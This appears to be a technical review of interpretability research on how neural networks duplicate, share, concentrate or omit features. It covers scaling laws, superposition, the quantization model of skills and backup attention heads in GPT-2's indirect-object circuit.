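Liu and Tegmark trained networks with one hidden layer to compute x² for x between −2 and 2. They used widths from 10 to 50 neurons and took the median loss over 1,000 random seeds at each width.

An older theory predicts that error falls much faster with more neurons than it would from averaging. A ReLU network's output is made of straight segments, and N neurons can produce about N of them, each with a length proportional to 1/N. The gap between a straight segment and a smooth curve is proportional to the square of the segment's length, so the squared error falls as 1/N⁴. In this account, every neuron adds a new segment and none duplicates another.

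| Activation | Exponent from segments | Exponent from averaging | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4 | 1 | 4 at first, then about 1 |
| SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU | no prediction | 1 | about 1 |

Doubling the width divides the loss by 16 if the exponent is 4 and by 2 if it is 1, so the difference is easy to see.

To find out what the copies were, Liu and Tegmark trained 1,000 networks with only two SiLU neurons. The losses clustered around several values. In the cluster with the lowest loss, the two neurons were mirror images, with input weights of 0.83 and −0.83, the same bias of −1.17 and the same output weight of 5.69. The symmetry cancels all odd powers of x, which leaves x² and a small error that begins with x⁴. With the paper's exact weights, the network outputs 0.003, 0.997 and 3.992 for x = 0, 1 and 2. Liu and Tegmark call this solution a lottery ticket because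 training reaches it only by luck. Mirror-image neurons also appeared in a network with 10,000 neurons.

They then checked whether wider networks do anything beyond averaging. For each width, they compared the losses with those the formula gives for two separately trained networks of half the width. At 20 and 40 neurons, the two distributions were similar, so the second half of the network seemed to add only more averaging. The full network did slightly better than the two half-width networks combined at four neurons, and far better at two.

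The explanation has weaknesses, and a note at the top of the paper calls the theory "questionable" but still supports the measurements. The errors of the mirror-image pairs were highly correlated. The 25 pairs in a 50-neuron network amounted to only about three independent copies, compared with one in a 10-neuron network. By that rough count, the loss should fall about threefold from 10 to 50 neurons, whereas the 1/N law implies a fivefold fall. The law also failed for some other functions. The loss kept falling as 1/N for x³ but levelled off for x⁴, possibly because the copies shared an error that averaging could not remove.

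*A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Law* (2024) extends the law to networks with several subtasks. In its experiments, the loss on a subtask was roughly inversely proportional to the number of neurons the network allocated to it. If this holds generally, the shares in a feature population would predict how well the network performs each subtask.

### Averaging over layers in language models

Researchers usually scale up a language model's width and depth together, so its number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width. A loss proportional to 1/width would then be inversely proportional to the cube root of the parameter count, which is an exponent of 1/3. Liu and Tegmark point out that this is close to the 0.34 measured for the Chinchilla family of models, though they could not rule out a coincidence.

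In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted width and depth separately, using about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models. They found an exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. They attribute the depth exponent to averaging, with layers as the copies, but the width exponent to the limited room for representing features. An exponent near 1 by itself is therefore weak evidence of averaging.

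Their other evidence comes from the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a word as it passes through the layers. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, most middle layers turned the hidden state by similar small angles for 99.6% of the words and word parts tested. Deeper models in the same family made smaller turns, roughly in inverse proportion to their depth, and successive changes had little correlation. This pattern would be expected if the layers were averaging their contributions. If each of ℓ layers contributes 1/ℓ of the result with an independent error, the total error is proportional to 1/√ℓ. For small errors, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ.

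The steps could also be small because the layers follow a smooth path, each continuing where the previous one stopped. To distinguish the two explanations, Liu and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a network with 128. When the layers of the 128-layer network were identical, so that it followed a smooth path, the exponent rose to about 3 with enough training. When its layers had independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1, as in the language models.

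This favours averaging but isn't conclusive, because insufficient training also gave an exponent near 1 for smooth paths. Layers could also average and still have different roles. Liu and colleagues traced how a larger Pythia model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and found two groups of layers that do different jobs. They suggest that averaging takes place within each group.

### Shared codes and concentrated codes

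The 1/N law assumes that a network learns copies of the same feature. According to van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, whether it does depends on the activation function. They study fully connected classifiers whose output is an average over N neurons, each contributing its activation times an output weight. They derive the distribution of weights among all networks that fit the training data, with smaller weights more probable, rather than following one training run. They let the number of neurons and the number of training examples grow without limit, in a fixed ratio.

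They define a neuron's code as the set of classes that activate it, and find three coding schemes:

| Activation function | Scheme | Which neurons carry the classes | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | analog | all of them, each responding to every class with a different strength | normally distributed |
| sigmoidal, levelling off at 0 and 1 | redundant | large groups that share the same code | one of a few fixed values |
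| ReLU | sparse | a handful, while the rest carry almost no information about the class | very large for the handful, small for the rest |

A simple estimate makes the difference between the last two plausible. To produce an output of 1, all N neurons could have an activation of 1 and an output weight of 1. A single ReLU neuron could do the same with an activation and an output weight of √N each, because their product cancels the division by N. If the activation grows in proportion to the input weights, the sum of squared weights is the same either way, so the penalty on large weights does not favor copies in a ReLU network. A sigmoidal neuron cannot have an activation above 1, so by itself it would need an output weight of at least N. The square of that weight is N times the total for N neurons with weights of 1, so sharing the feature incurs a much smaller penalty. The full calculation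 is needed to show that a ReLU network does concentrate its code, because this estimate shows only that it can.

For sigmoidal networks, the theory predicts a complete population, including the fraction of neurons with each code. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested it with 500 neurons and three classes, which made up a half, a quarter and a quarter of the examples. The target output was 1 for the correct class and a lower value for the other two. The list of codes depended on that lower value:

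| Target for the wrong classes | Codes found |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | each class alone and each pair of classes (six codes) |
| 0.3 | the largest class alone and each pair (four codes) |
| 0.4 | each pair (three codes) |
| 0.5 | each pair, and a small group active for all three classes (four codes) |

The examples and their classes stayed the same throughout, so predicting which codes the network contains requires knowing how it was trained as well as its task.

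In a network with 500 ReLU neurons, three neurons each carried one class. The same happened in a network with 100 ReLU neurons trained to recognise the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. Those three neurons also responded correctly to new images. The results were less clear for photographs. A sigmoidal network trained on 100 images from three classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, had a redundant code for its training images but not for new ones.

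Van Meegen and Sompolinsky suggest that researchers had not seen these schemes before because the theory uses a weight decay that depends on the size of the training set, which is uncommon in practice. ReLU networks also don't learn sparse codes on every task. In modular addition, 512 ReLU neurons shared eleven frequencies, probably because a single neuron can recognise a class but cannot compute a sum.

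A common way to compare networks is to measure how similar each network's activations are for each pair of inputs. This cannot show how many neurons carry the same feature, because the pattern of similarities is the same, up to a constant factor, whether each class activates one neuron or half of them.

### Neurons as random draws

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2024) models the neurons in a trained layer as independent random draws from a learned distribution. The occupancy model for modular addition has the same form, with each neuron drawing one frequency. In the simplest version of the rainbow model, each neuron instead draws its weight vector from a normal distribution specified by a covariance matrix. The features are the directions in which the weights vary most. Every neuron carries a random mixture of them, so there are no separate copies to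 count. The closest equivalent to a feature's share is the fraction of the variance along its direction.

Guth and colleagues tested this version by replacing all the neurons in a network. They trained an image classifier with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and estimated the covariance matrix of each layer. Then they drew a new first layer at random. Its activations were approximately a rotation of the original ones, so they calculated that rotation and applied it to the distribution for the second layer before drawing from it. They repeated this for each remaining layer.

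| Network at the largest width | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| trained | 92% |
| resampled | 85% |
| resampled, with a retrained final classifier | 89% |

Most comparable methods without learned features stay below 83%, so the covariance matrices preserve most of what the network learned, even though none of its original neurons remain. In a smaller network with 128 neurons in the layer studied, about 30 directions were enough to maintain the accuracy.

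This works partly because the neurons start as random draws from a normal distribution, and training mainly stretches that distribution along certain directions. The neurons otherwise hardly move relative to one another, so undoing the stretch would nearly recover their starting weights.

The model fails for narrow networks and is inadequate for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, at the widths used in practice. A single normal distribution cannot reproduce the neurons in ImageNet classifiers that specialise in recognisable objects or patterns. The CIFAR-10 result also relied on an architecture with fixed filters for detecting edges and textures. Ordinary image networks learn these filters, and the learned filters are not normally distributed. Guth and colleagues suggest a mixture of normal distributions, which would allow for distinct groups of neurons.

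The assumption that neurons are drawn independently is also doubtful. Guth and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, after long training, a network can approximate its target better than independent draws would allow. That requires the neurons to compensate for one another's errors. The unusually even shares that Kam and colleagues measured in modular addition are also hard to reconcile with independent draws.

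### Neurons that carry several features

A network can mix features even when it has enough neurons to keep them apart. In *Expanding the scope of superposition*, Larson trained a small network on modular addition with a layer that multiplies its inputs. Each of the four columns in its embedding combined the same two frequencies, although the network had room to represent them separately. The weights of the next layer were close to 1 or −1. Multiplying both sets of weights by a suitable matrix separated the frequencies without changing what the network computed.

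Larson calls this arrangement a symmetric mixture and explains it as a way to make the scores larger. For example, four neurons can carry four features A to D with these signs:

| Neuron | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | + | − |
| 3 | + | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | + |

To read feature B, the next layer adds neurons 1 and 3 and subtracts neurons 2 and 4. The other features cancel, leaving four times B. If no weight can exceed 1, a neuron carrying B alone would pass it on at only its original strength. Larger scores reduce the loss when the network's answer is already right.

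Larson expects mixing when a network trains with weight decay or a similar restriction. But ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is the same for four separate neurons with weights of 2 as for the sixteen weights in the table. The separate neurons also pass on each feature at four times its strength, because they double it on the way in and again on the way out. Larson's explanation therefore needs a limit on each individual weight. Larson also predicts mixtures in the word embeddings of language models, but has not tested this.

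Features can also share only some of their neurons. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), a small network learned a formula made of two-input ANDs. Six neurons carried one AND, five carried another and four carried a third. Together, these three sets contain only nine different neurons, and one neuron belongs to all three. Assigning each neuron only to its dominant feature would therefore give the wrong number of copies.

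### Deleting some of a feature's neurons

The table shows how these theories differ in their predictions about damage to a wide layer. The averaging theory's predictions are for the case where the remaining copies have their output weights rescaled.

| Theory | Effect of deleting a random tenth of the neurons | Neurons to delete to eliminate one feature |
|---|---|---|
| averaging of independent copies | squared error rises by about 11% | every copy |
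| redundant code | each group's contribution shrinks by about a tenth | a whole group |
| sparse code with three key neurons | 73% chance that all three survive | one |
| rainbow model | every feature becomes slightly less accurate | most of the layer |

A test that deletes neurons at random could easily mistake a sparse code for a redundant one. If three of a layer's 500 neurons are key to a class, deleting one neuron at random has a 0.6% chance of affecting that class, but deleting the right one removes the class's main carrier. In a symmetric mixture such as Larson's four-neuron arrangement, deleting any one neuron reduces every feature from four times its original strength to three times, and each feature leaks into the other three at its original strength.

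Rescaling matters a great deal when the output is a number. Suppose that 25 equal pairs of neurons compute x², and a researcher removes one pair and its share of the constant term. All outputs fall by 4%, which adds a mean squared error of about 0.005, compared with a total error of about 0.00001 for the two-neuron network described above. The added error comes almost entirely from the missing 4%, so it is little evidence of whether the other pairs can compute x². Liu and Tegmark avoided this problem by refitting the output weights after keeping only the best pair from networks with 50 neurons. On average, the result was similar to or worse than a two-neuron network trained from scratch, so a pair can work alone, but with a larger error than the full network.

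*Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) kept random subsets of the neurons in a classifier's last hidden layer and measured how large a subset had to be to classify nearly all the training images correctly. It could delete the other neurons without retraining because shrinking all of a classifier's scores by the same factor doesn't change which is highest.

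| Task | Neurons in the layer | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | about 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 |
| CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | 1,024 | about 200 |

Each layer thus contained roughly five to ten separate groups of neurons that could each do the full layer's job. Above the minimum size, adding neurons reduced the remaining excess error on new images in proportion to 1/√n, just as the typical error of an average falls with more samples. The differences between a subset and the full layer also looked like independent noise. Each group copies the layer's whole set of features, so the experiment doesn't show how many neurons carry any particular feature.

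The copies appeared only in networks trained with weight decay until they made no errors on the training images. On ImageNet, Doimo and colleagues found no copies, even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer. That network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of its neurons were not enough to reconstruct the activity of the rest. They conclude that the layer was too narrow to represent all the relevant features more than once.

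## Which features are left out when there is not room for all

A layer too narrow to hold several copies of each feature may hold no copy of some features. Researchers have two main models for predicting which features a network leaves out, one based on the room in a layer and the other on the order in which a network learns skills. Both start from how useful each feature is. Usefulness could not matter in addition modulo a prime, because all frequencies are equally useful there.

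### More features than dimensions

A layer with m neurons has m dimensions, so at most m feature directions can be at right angles to one another. The layer can store more than m features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, where an active feature produces a weak false signal for every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

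Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. The input x lists the strengths of n invented features. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and reconstructs it:

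h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction Wᵢ for feature i. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. The loss adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues invented the features, so they could see exactly which ones a trained network omitted. The network could give a feature its own dimension, make it share dimensions with others, or omit it.

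How many features a network left out depended on how often the features were active. One network had five features and two dimensions. When all the features were always active, it gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented the four most important as two pairs, each sharing a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and left out only the least important. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

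### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two features and a single number h in which to store them. Suppose each feature is active with probability q, feature 1 has importance 1, and feature 2 has importance I ≤ 1. The network can store only feature 1, or it can store both features in opposite directions.

If it drops feature 2, the best it can do is always to output that feature's average, q/2. The loss is then the feature's variance times its importance:

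L_drop = I · (q/3 − q²/4)

If the features share the dimension, then h = x₁ − x₂. With both biases at zero, the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only feature 1 is active, with strength 0.7, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which are both correct. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.7. When both features are active, with strengths 0.7 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability q², so

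L_share = (1 + I) · q²/6

Sharing gives lower loss when q is below 4I/(2 + 5I). This threshold is 57% when the two features are equally important, but only 16% when the second is a tenth as important as the first.

| Chance that each feature is active | Drop, I = 1 | Share, I = 1 | Drop, I = 0.1 | Share, I = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.0083 | 0.183 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.0104 | 0.046 |
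| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |

When features are rare, the loss from dropping one is roughly proportional to q, while the loss from sharing is proportional to q², because two rare features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues also trained ten networks at each combination of importance and rarity. The trained networks switched abruptly from one arrangement to another, as in the calculation.

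### Dividing up the dimensions

For more features, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions as a budget. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities sum to at most the number of dimensions.

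A network with the lowest possible loss gives each feature capacity until the marginal benefit falls to a threshold λ, which is the same for all features. A feature is left out if its marginal benefit is below λ even at zero capacity, and it gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above λ at a capacity of 1. Features between these two cases share dimensions with other features.

Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a network with the square activation that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. They give all features the same variance, so rarity matters only through the kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature's value. If a feature is active with probability q and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, k = 9/(5q). For k above 3, the network drops feature i if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1) and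 gives it a whole dimension if vᵢ is above λ. For k up to 3, where features are active at least 60% of the time, sharing dimensions has no advantage and the network keeps only the most important features.

Their formulas give these thresholds for six features in three dimensions, when five of the features have importance 1:

| Chance that each feature is active | The sixth is dropped if its importance is below | The sixth gets its own dimension if its importance is above |
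|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.018 | 2.5 |

The thresholds do not carry over to other tasks. When Scherlis and colleagues trained the autoencoder with six features and three dimensions, features remained in superposition even if they were orders of magnitude more important than the rest. Many capacities stayed near 1/2, because that network tends to arrange features in opposite pairs. But both networks dropped a feature that was much less important than the others.

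### Omissions among identical features

Networks can also omit features when all are equally useful. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, each equally likely to be active, with about 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, the features split into a group with clearly non-zero vectors and a group with vectors close to zero. The second group was smaller in wider networks, and networks that were wide enough represented every feature. The task treats all features alike, so which ones are omitted must depend on the random starting weights or the random training examples.

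The two groups arise because dropping a feature and representing it have different costs. Dropping it costs a fixed amount, which depends on its variance. Representing it causes interference, which grows with the average number E of features active at once and shrinks with the width. Guo and colleagues find that the costs balance at a critical width of about

E · ln(n/E),

up to a constant factor. For E = 50 and n = 10,000, the expression is 265. With a million features and the same E, it is 495, so a hundred times as many features need less than twice the width. Doubling E to 100 among the original 10,000 features raises it to 461, almost as much.

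When some features are rarer than others, a network represents the rarest last. This differs from the two-feature example, in which rarity favoured sharing, because both features there were equally rare. In a crowded layer, interference adds noise to a feature's output even while the feature is inactive. The loss from that noise hardly depends on how rare the feature is, whereas the benefit of representing the feature is proportional to how often it occurs. Guo and colleagues found that a layer must be wider to represent all the features when they are unequal, even though the loss is lower because common features get more room.

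### How omissions change the loss

If a network drops features, its loss should depend on how common those features are. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this in autoencoders where the i-th most common feature is active with probability proportional to 1/i^α. They used weight decay to control the share of features the network represented. Ordinary weight decay left only the most common features, while a reversed version that pulls each feature's direction towards length 1 made the network represent nearly all features.

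When the network represented only some of the features, the loss was close to 4/3 times the sum of the omitted features' probabilities, where 4/3 is the average square of an active feature's strength. If the network represents the m most common features and α is above 1, this sum falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). When the network represents all the features, the loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlap between two directions is typically about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m over a wide range of α. For steeper distributions, the measured exponent of this decline was about 2(α − 1).

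| α | Fall in loss from doubling the width, partial coverage | Fall in loss from doubling the width, full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |

Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of language models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or part of a word, as a feature, and took its direction from the weights that produce the model's output. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size had an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They conclude that the models represent all tokens in superposition.

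The exponent alone is weak evidence for this, since averaging over copies also predicts a value near 1. The overlaps are more direct evidence, but only about tokens. A model could have a direction for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary and still lack directions for many rarer concepts that take several words to express. It is also unclear why language models would have a direction for every token, because they train without the reversed weight decay that the autoencoders needed.

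### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, predict which features a network leaves out without describing how it stores them. They assume that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible skills, or "quanta", each of which it has either learned or not. Networks learn the most useful skills first, so a larger network has the same skills as a smaller one, plus some rarer ones.

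The model also assumes that use follows a Zipf distribution, similar to that of words in a text. The k-th most used skill is needed for a fraction

qₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

of all predictions, where the zeta function ζ makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one skill, and that its loss is b before the network learns that skill and a afterwards. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

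L = a + (b − a) · (qₙ₊₁ + qₙ₊₂ + …).

For large n, the sum is close to an integral, and the integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α. This gives the power law

L ≈ a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α).

This is essentially the same calculation as for the autoencoder with partial coverage, where the loss is also a sum over whatever the network leaves out.

To predict the effect of network size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). For limited data, they assume that a skill needs at least τ examples to be learned. With D examples, the last skill learned, n, satisfies D · qₙ = τ, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

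Rare skills account for more of the total use when α is smaller. A network needs about 5.7 times as many skills to halve its excess loss when α = 0.4, and about 4,200 times as many when α = 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues measured for language models.

### A test with 500 known skills

Michaud and colleagues built a task called multitask sparse parity, in which they knew every skill and how often it was needed. Each input has 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is a 1, and its position shows which of 500 subtasks to perform. Each subtask uses its own fixed set of three of the other 100 bits, and the network must decide whether their sum is odd or even. With α = 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about 1 in 17,000.

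The experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 ReLU neurons and training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell smoothly as a power law, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. Networks with more neurons or data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of how often the subtasks were used. Here the theory did predict how the number of subtasks learned grows with the amount of data D, which was approximately as D^(1/(α+1)).

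Michaud and colleagues found less regular results when they varied the number of neurons. They suggest that the starting weights partly determine which subtasks a network learns. If so, ranking subtasks by how often they are used would not fully predict which ones a small network leaves out. The exponent for parameters was also below α when α was small and above it when α was large.

Learning times also deviated from the prediction. The measured relationship implies that a subtask 100 times rarer takes about 42 times as long to learn, rather than the 100 times expected if learning time were inversely proportional to use. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.45 in the number of training steps instead of the predicted 0.29.

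The optimizer may be part of the reason. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rarer task, and progressed rapidly on it after it had finished learning the common one. They explain this as competition between skills, in which the common skill dominates the direction of each update until it is learned, and adaptive optimizers such as Adam then let the network learn the rare skill quickly. When they repeated the experiment with 500 subtasks, the exponents changed with Adam's settings and did not exactly match either the quantization model or their own simplest alternative.

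Competition between skills can affect which ones a network learns, as well as how long it takes to learn them. In a simplified model with more skills than dimensions, *Physics of Skill Learning* found that performance on some skills fell below random guessing because they conflicted with stronger ones.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody has a list of the skills that a language model could learn, so Michaud and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence. They measured the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings, on about 10 million tokens. The losses of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model's loss did not fit it.

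On some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size, as it would if the prediction depended on one skill. On most tokens, it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as a sign that predicting those tokens uses many skills, but they acknowledge that a gradual process without discrete skills might explain it more simply. They evaluated only one training run for each model size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

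They then tried to find the skills in the smallest model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted correctly and confidently, calculated how each prediction would change the model's weights in training, and grouped tokens with similar changes. For example, one group consisted of predictions that continue a numbered sequence. If the groups correspond to skills, the theory predicts that their sizes fall with rank as a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

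This agreement is not strong evidence, because Michaud and colleagues got a slope of about −1.1 when they applied the method to multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4. The method also starts from tokens that the model predicts well, so it cannot find skills that the model lacks.

### When order of use is not enough

A network might lack a frequently used skill because its architecture cannot express it. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the quantization model to distinguish such skills from those the architecture can express. A more expressive architecture can therefore learn more skills with the same number of parameters and the same data.

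Data can also limit what a model learns. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeating the same text does not create new rare skills to learn. If the text contains too few examples of a skill, a larger model may still not learn it.

The quantization model also treats skills as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises this assumption because it leaves out how skills build on one another. Language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, according to research cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026). A common skill with a rare component could therefore appear later than expected from how often the skill is used.

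A network that performs poorly on a skill may still have learned some of the features behind it. In the experiments in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually learned internal features before they suddenly mastered the task.

### What separately trained classifiers share

Another way to study omissions is to train several networks on the same task and compare their features. In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024) did this with 20 image classifiers, each trained on a random 45,000 images from CIFAR-10. They defined a feature as one of the main directions in which the last hidden layer's activations vary, and matched features from different networks if their values on the test images were strongly correlated.

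A few features occurred in many images, but most were rare. The more images contained a feature, the more of the 20 networks had learned it. Pairs of networks with more features in common tended to make more of the same mistakes.

The method may account for part of the link between how common a feature is and how many networks share it. An image counts as containing a feature if any of the networks detects it there, so a feature found in more networks has more chances to be counted. The definition also limits each network's features to directions at right angles to each other, which rules out superposition. The comparison omits any feature that none of the 20 networks learned.

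Jiang and colleagues describe learning as a weighted lottery, in which each network draws a limited number of features and is more likely to draw common ones. Two networks of the same size can therefore lack different features, unlike in the quantization model. In their standard example, a network learns 7 of the 20 common features of a class and 3 of the 180 rare ones.

| Networks compared | Common features found in at least one | Rare features found in at least one |
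|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 88% | 8% |
| 20 | 99.98% | 29% |

The percentages come from random draws within each type, and the example's settings are not measurements of CIFAR-10. If real networks behave similarly, pooling the features of many networks would soon capture nearly all the common ones but miss most of the rare ones.

### Equal and unequal usefulness

The occupancy model for modular addition also treats learning as random, but it gives every frequency the same chance of being learned. It can therefore predict how many frequencies a network will lack, but not which ones. When features differ in usefulness, a researcher who knows how useful each one is can also predict which are most likely to be missing. The experiments by Kunin and colleagues are an intermediate case. The task was still modular addition, but the input code gave some frequencies a larger magnitude, and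 the network learned the frequencies in a predictable order.

The consequences of leaving out a feature also differ. In modular addition, every frequency contributes to the same answer, so the remaining frequencies can compensate for missing ones. For example, the hand-set networks of He and colleagues had almost no loss with eight of the eleven frequencies. In the autoencoder, no feature can replace another. If it drops three of eleven equally important and equally common features and reconstructs the others perfectly, its loss is 27% of what it would be if it represented none of them.

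A network can therefore reach low loss while learning only a small share of the features, because the omitted ones may be redundant, as in modular addition, or too rare to affect the average loss much. Omitted rare features matter more for a safety analysis, because a rarely used feature can still have serious effects when it is active. Sparse autoencoder dictionaries also often lack rare concepts, so a concept's absence from a dictionary does not show whether the language model lacks it.

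## Backup components in language-model circuits

An analyst can miss a component in a network if another component does the same job. The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

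### The circuit and its backups

The circuit consists of attention heads. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, gathers information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the hidden state. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. Wang and colleagues gave 26 of them one of seven roles:

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
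|---|---|---|
| duplicate-token | 3 | detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| previous-token | 2 | write information about each word into the position after it |
| induction | 4 | use that information to detect the repeated "John" in another way |
| S-inhibition | 4 | steer the name movers away from the repeated subject, "John" |
| name mover | 3 | attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
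| negative name mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| backup name mover | 8 | help to raise the score of "Mary" once the name movers stop working |

They measured performance by the logit difference, the correct name's score minus the other name's score. It averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of sentences. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which names appear but keeps more general information, such as the fact that a name is there.

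Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads then had a larger direct effect on the scores, and the negative name movers opposed the correct name less than before. Wang and colleagues classified a head as a backup if it had no other role and an effect above 2%, which gave eight heads. They describe this choice as arbitrary, and a different cut-off could have given a different number. Four of the eight resemble the name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John".

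### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference after knocking out every head outside C. C∖K means C without the heads in the set K.

*Faithfulness* means that the circuit alone performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

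*Completeness* means that the circuit and the model also perform alike after the same damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. If the model copes much better than the circuit, something outside the circuit must be helping. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so the team tested a sample. The difference was small for random sets and for sets made up of a whole role. But a search that chose heads one at a time to increase the difference found sets for which it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several roles, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

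*Minimality* means that every head v in the circuit matters in some situation. For each v, there should be a set K of other heads in the circuit for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. Every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some contributed little more than that.

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. A smaller circuit of only 13 heads, with no backups or negative name movers, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's, which made it more faithful by this measure than the 26-head circuit. Knocking out random sets of heads, or all the heads with a given role, showed that it was incomplete. The criteria can also conflict, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a circuit cannot always satisfy all three.

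### Why single deletions undercount

Suppose a model has three components. A and B can each do a task alone, and C does not contribute to it. The model scores 1 if it can do the task and 0 if it can't.

| Components deleted | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

When two components back each other up, deleting either one alone leaves the score at 1, so an analyst who counts only components with an effect would find none. If the analyst deletes them cumulatively, the first deletion has no effect and the remaining component then appears indispensable. The analyst would count one component instead of two, and which one depends on the order of deletion.

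The circuit {B} is perfectly faithful but fails the completeness test, because deleting B leaves the circuit with a score of 0 and the model with a score of 1. To find the missing component, the analyst could also start with everything deleted and restore one component at a time. Restoring A or B raises the score to 1, while restoring C has no effect. However, this method misses components that work only together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines deletion with restoration to find both redundant and jointly necessary connections.

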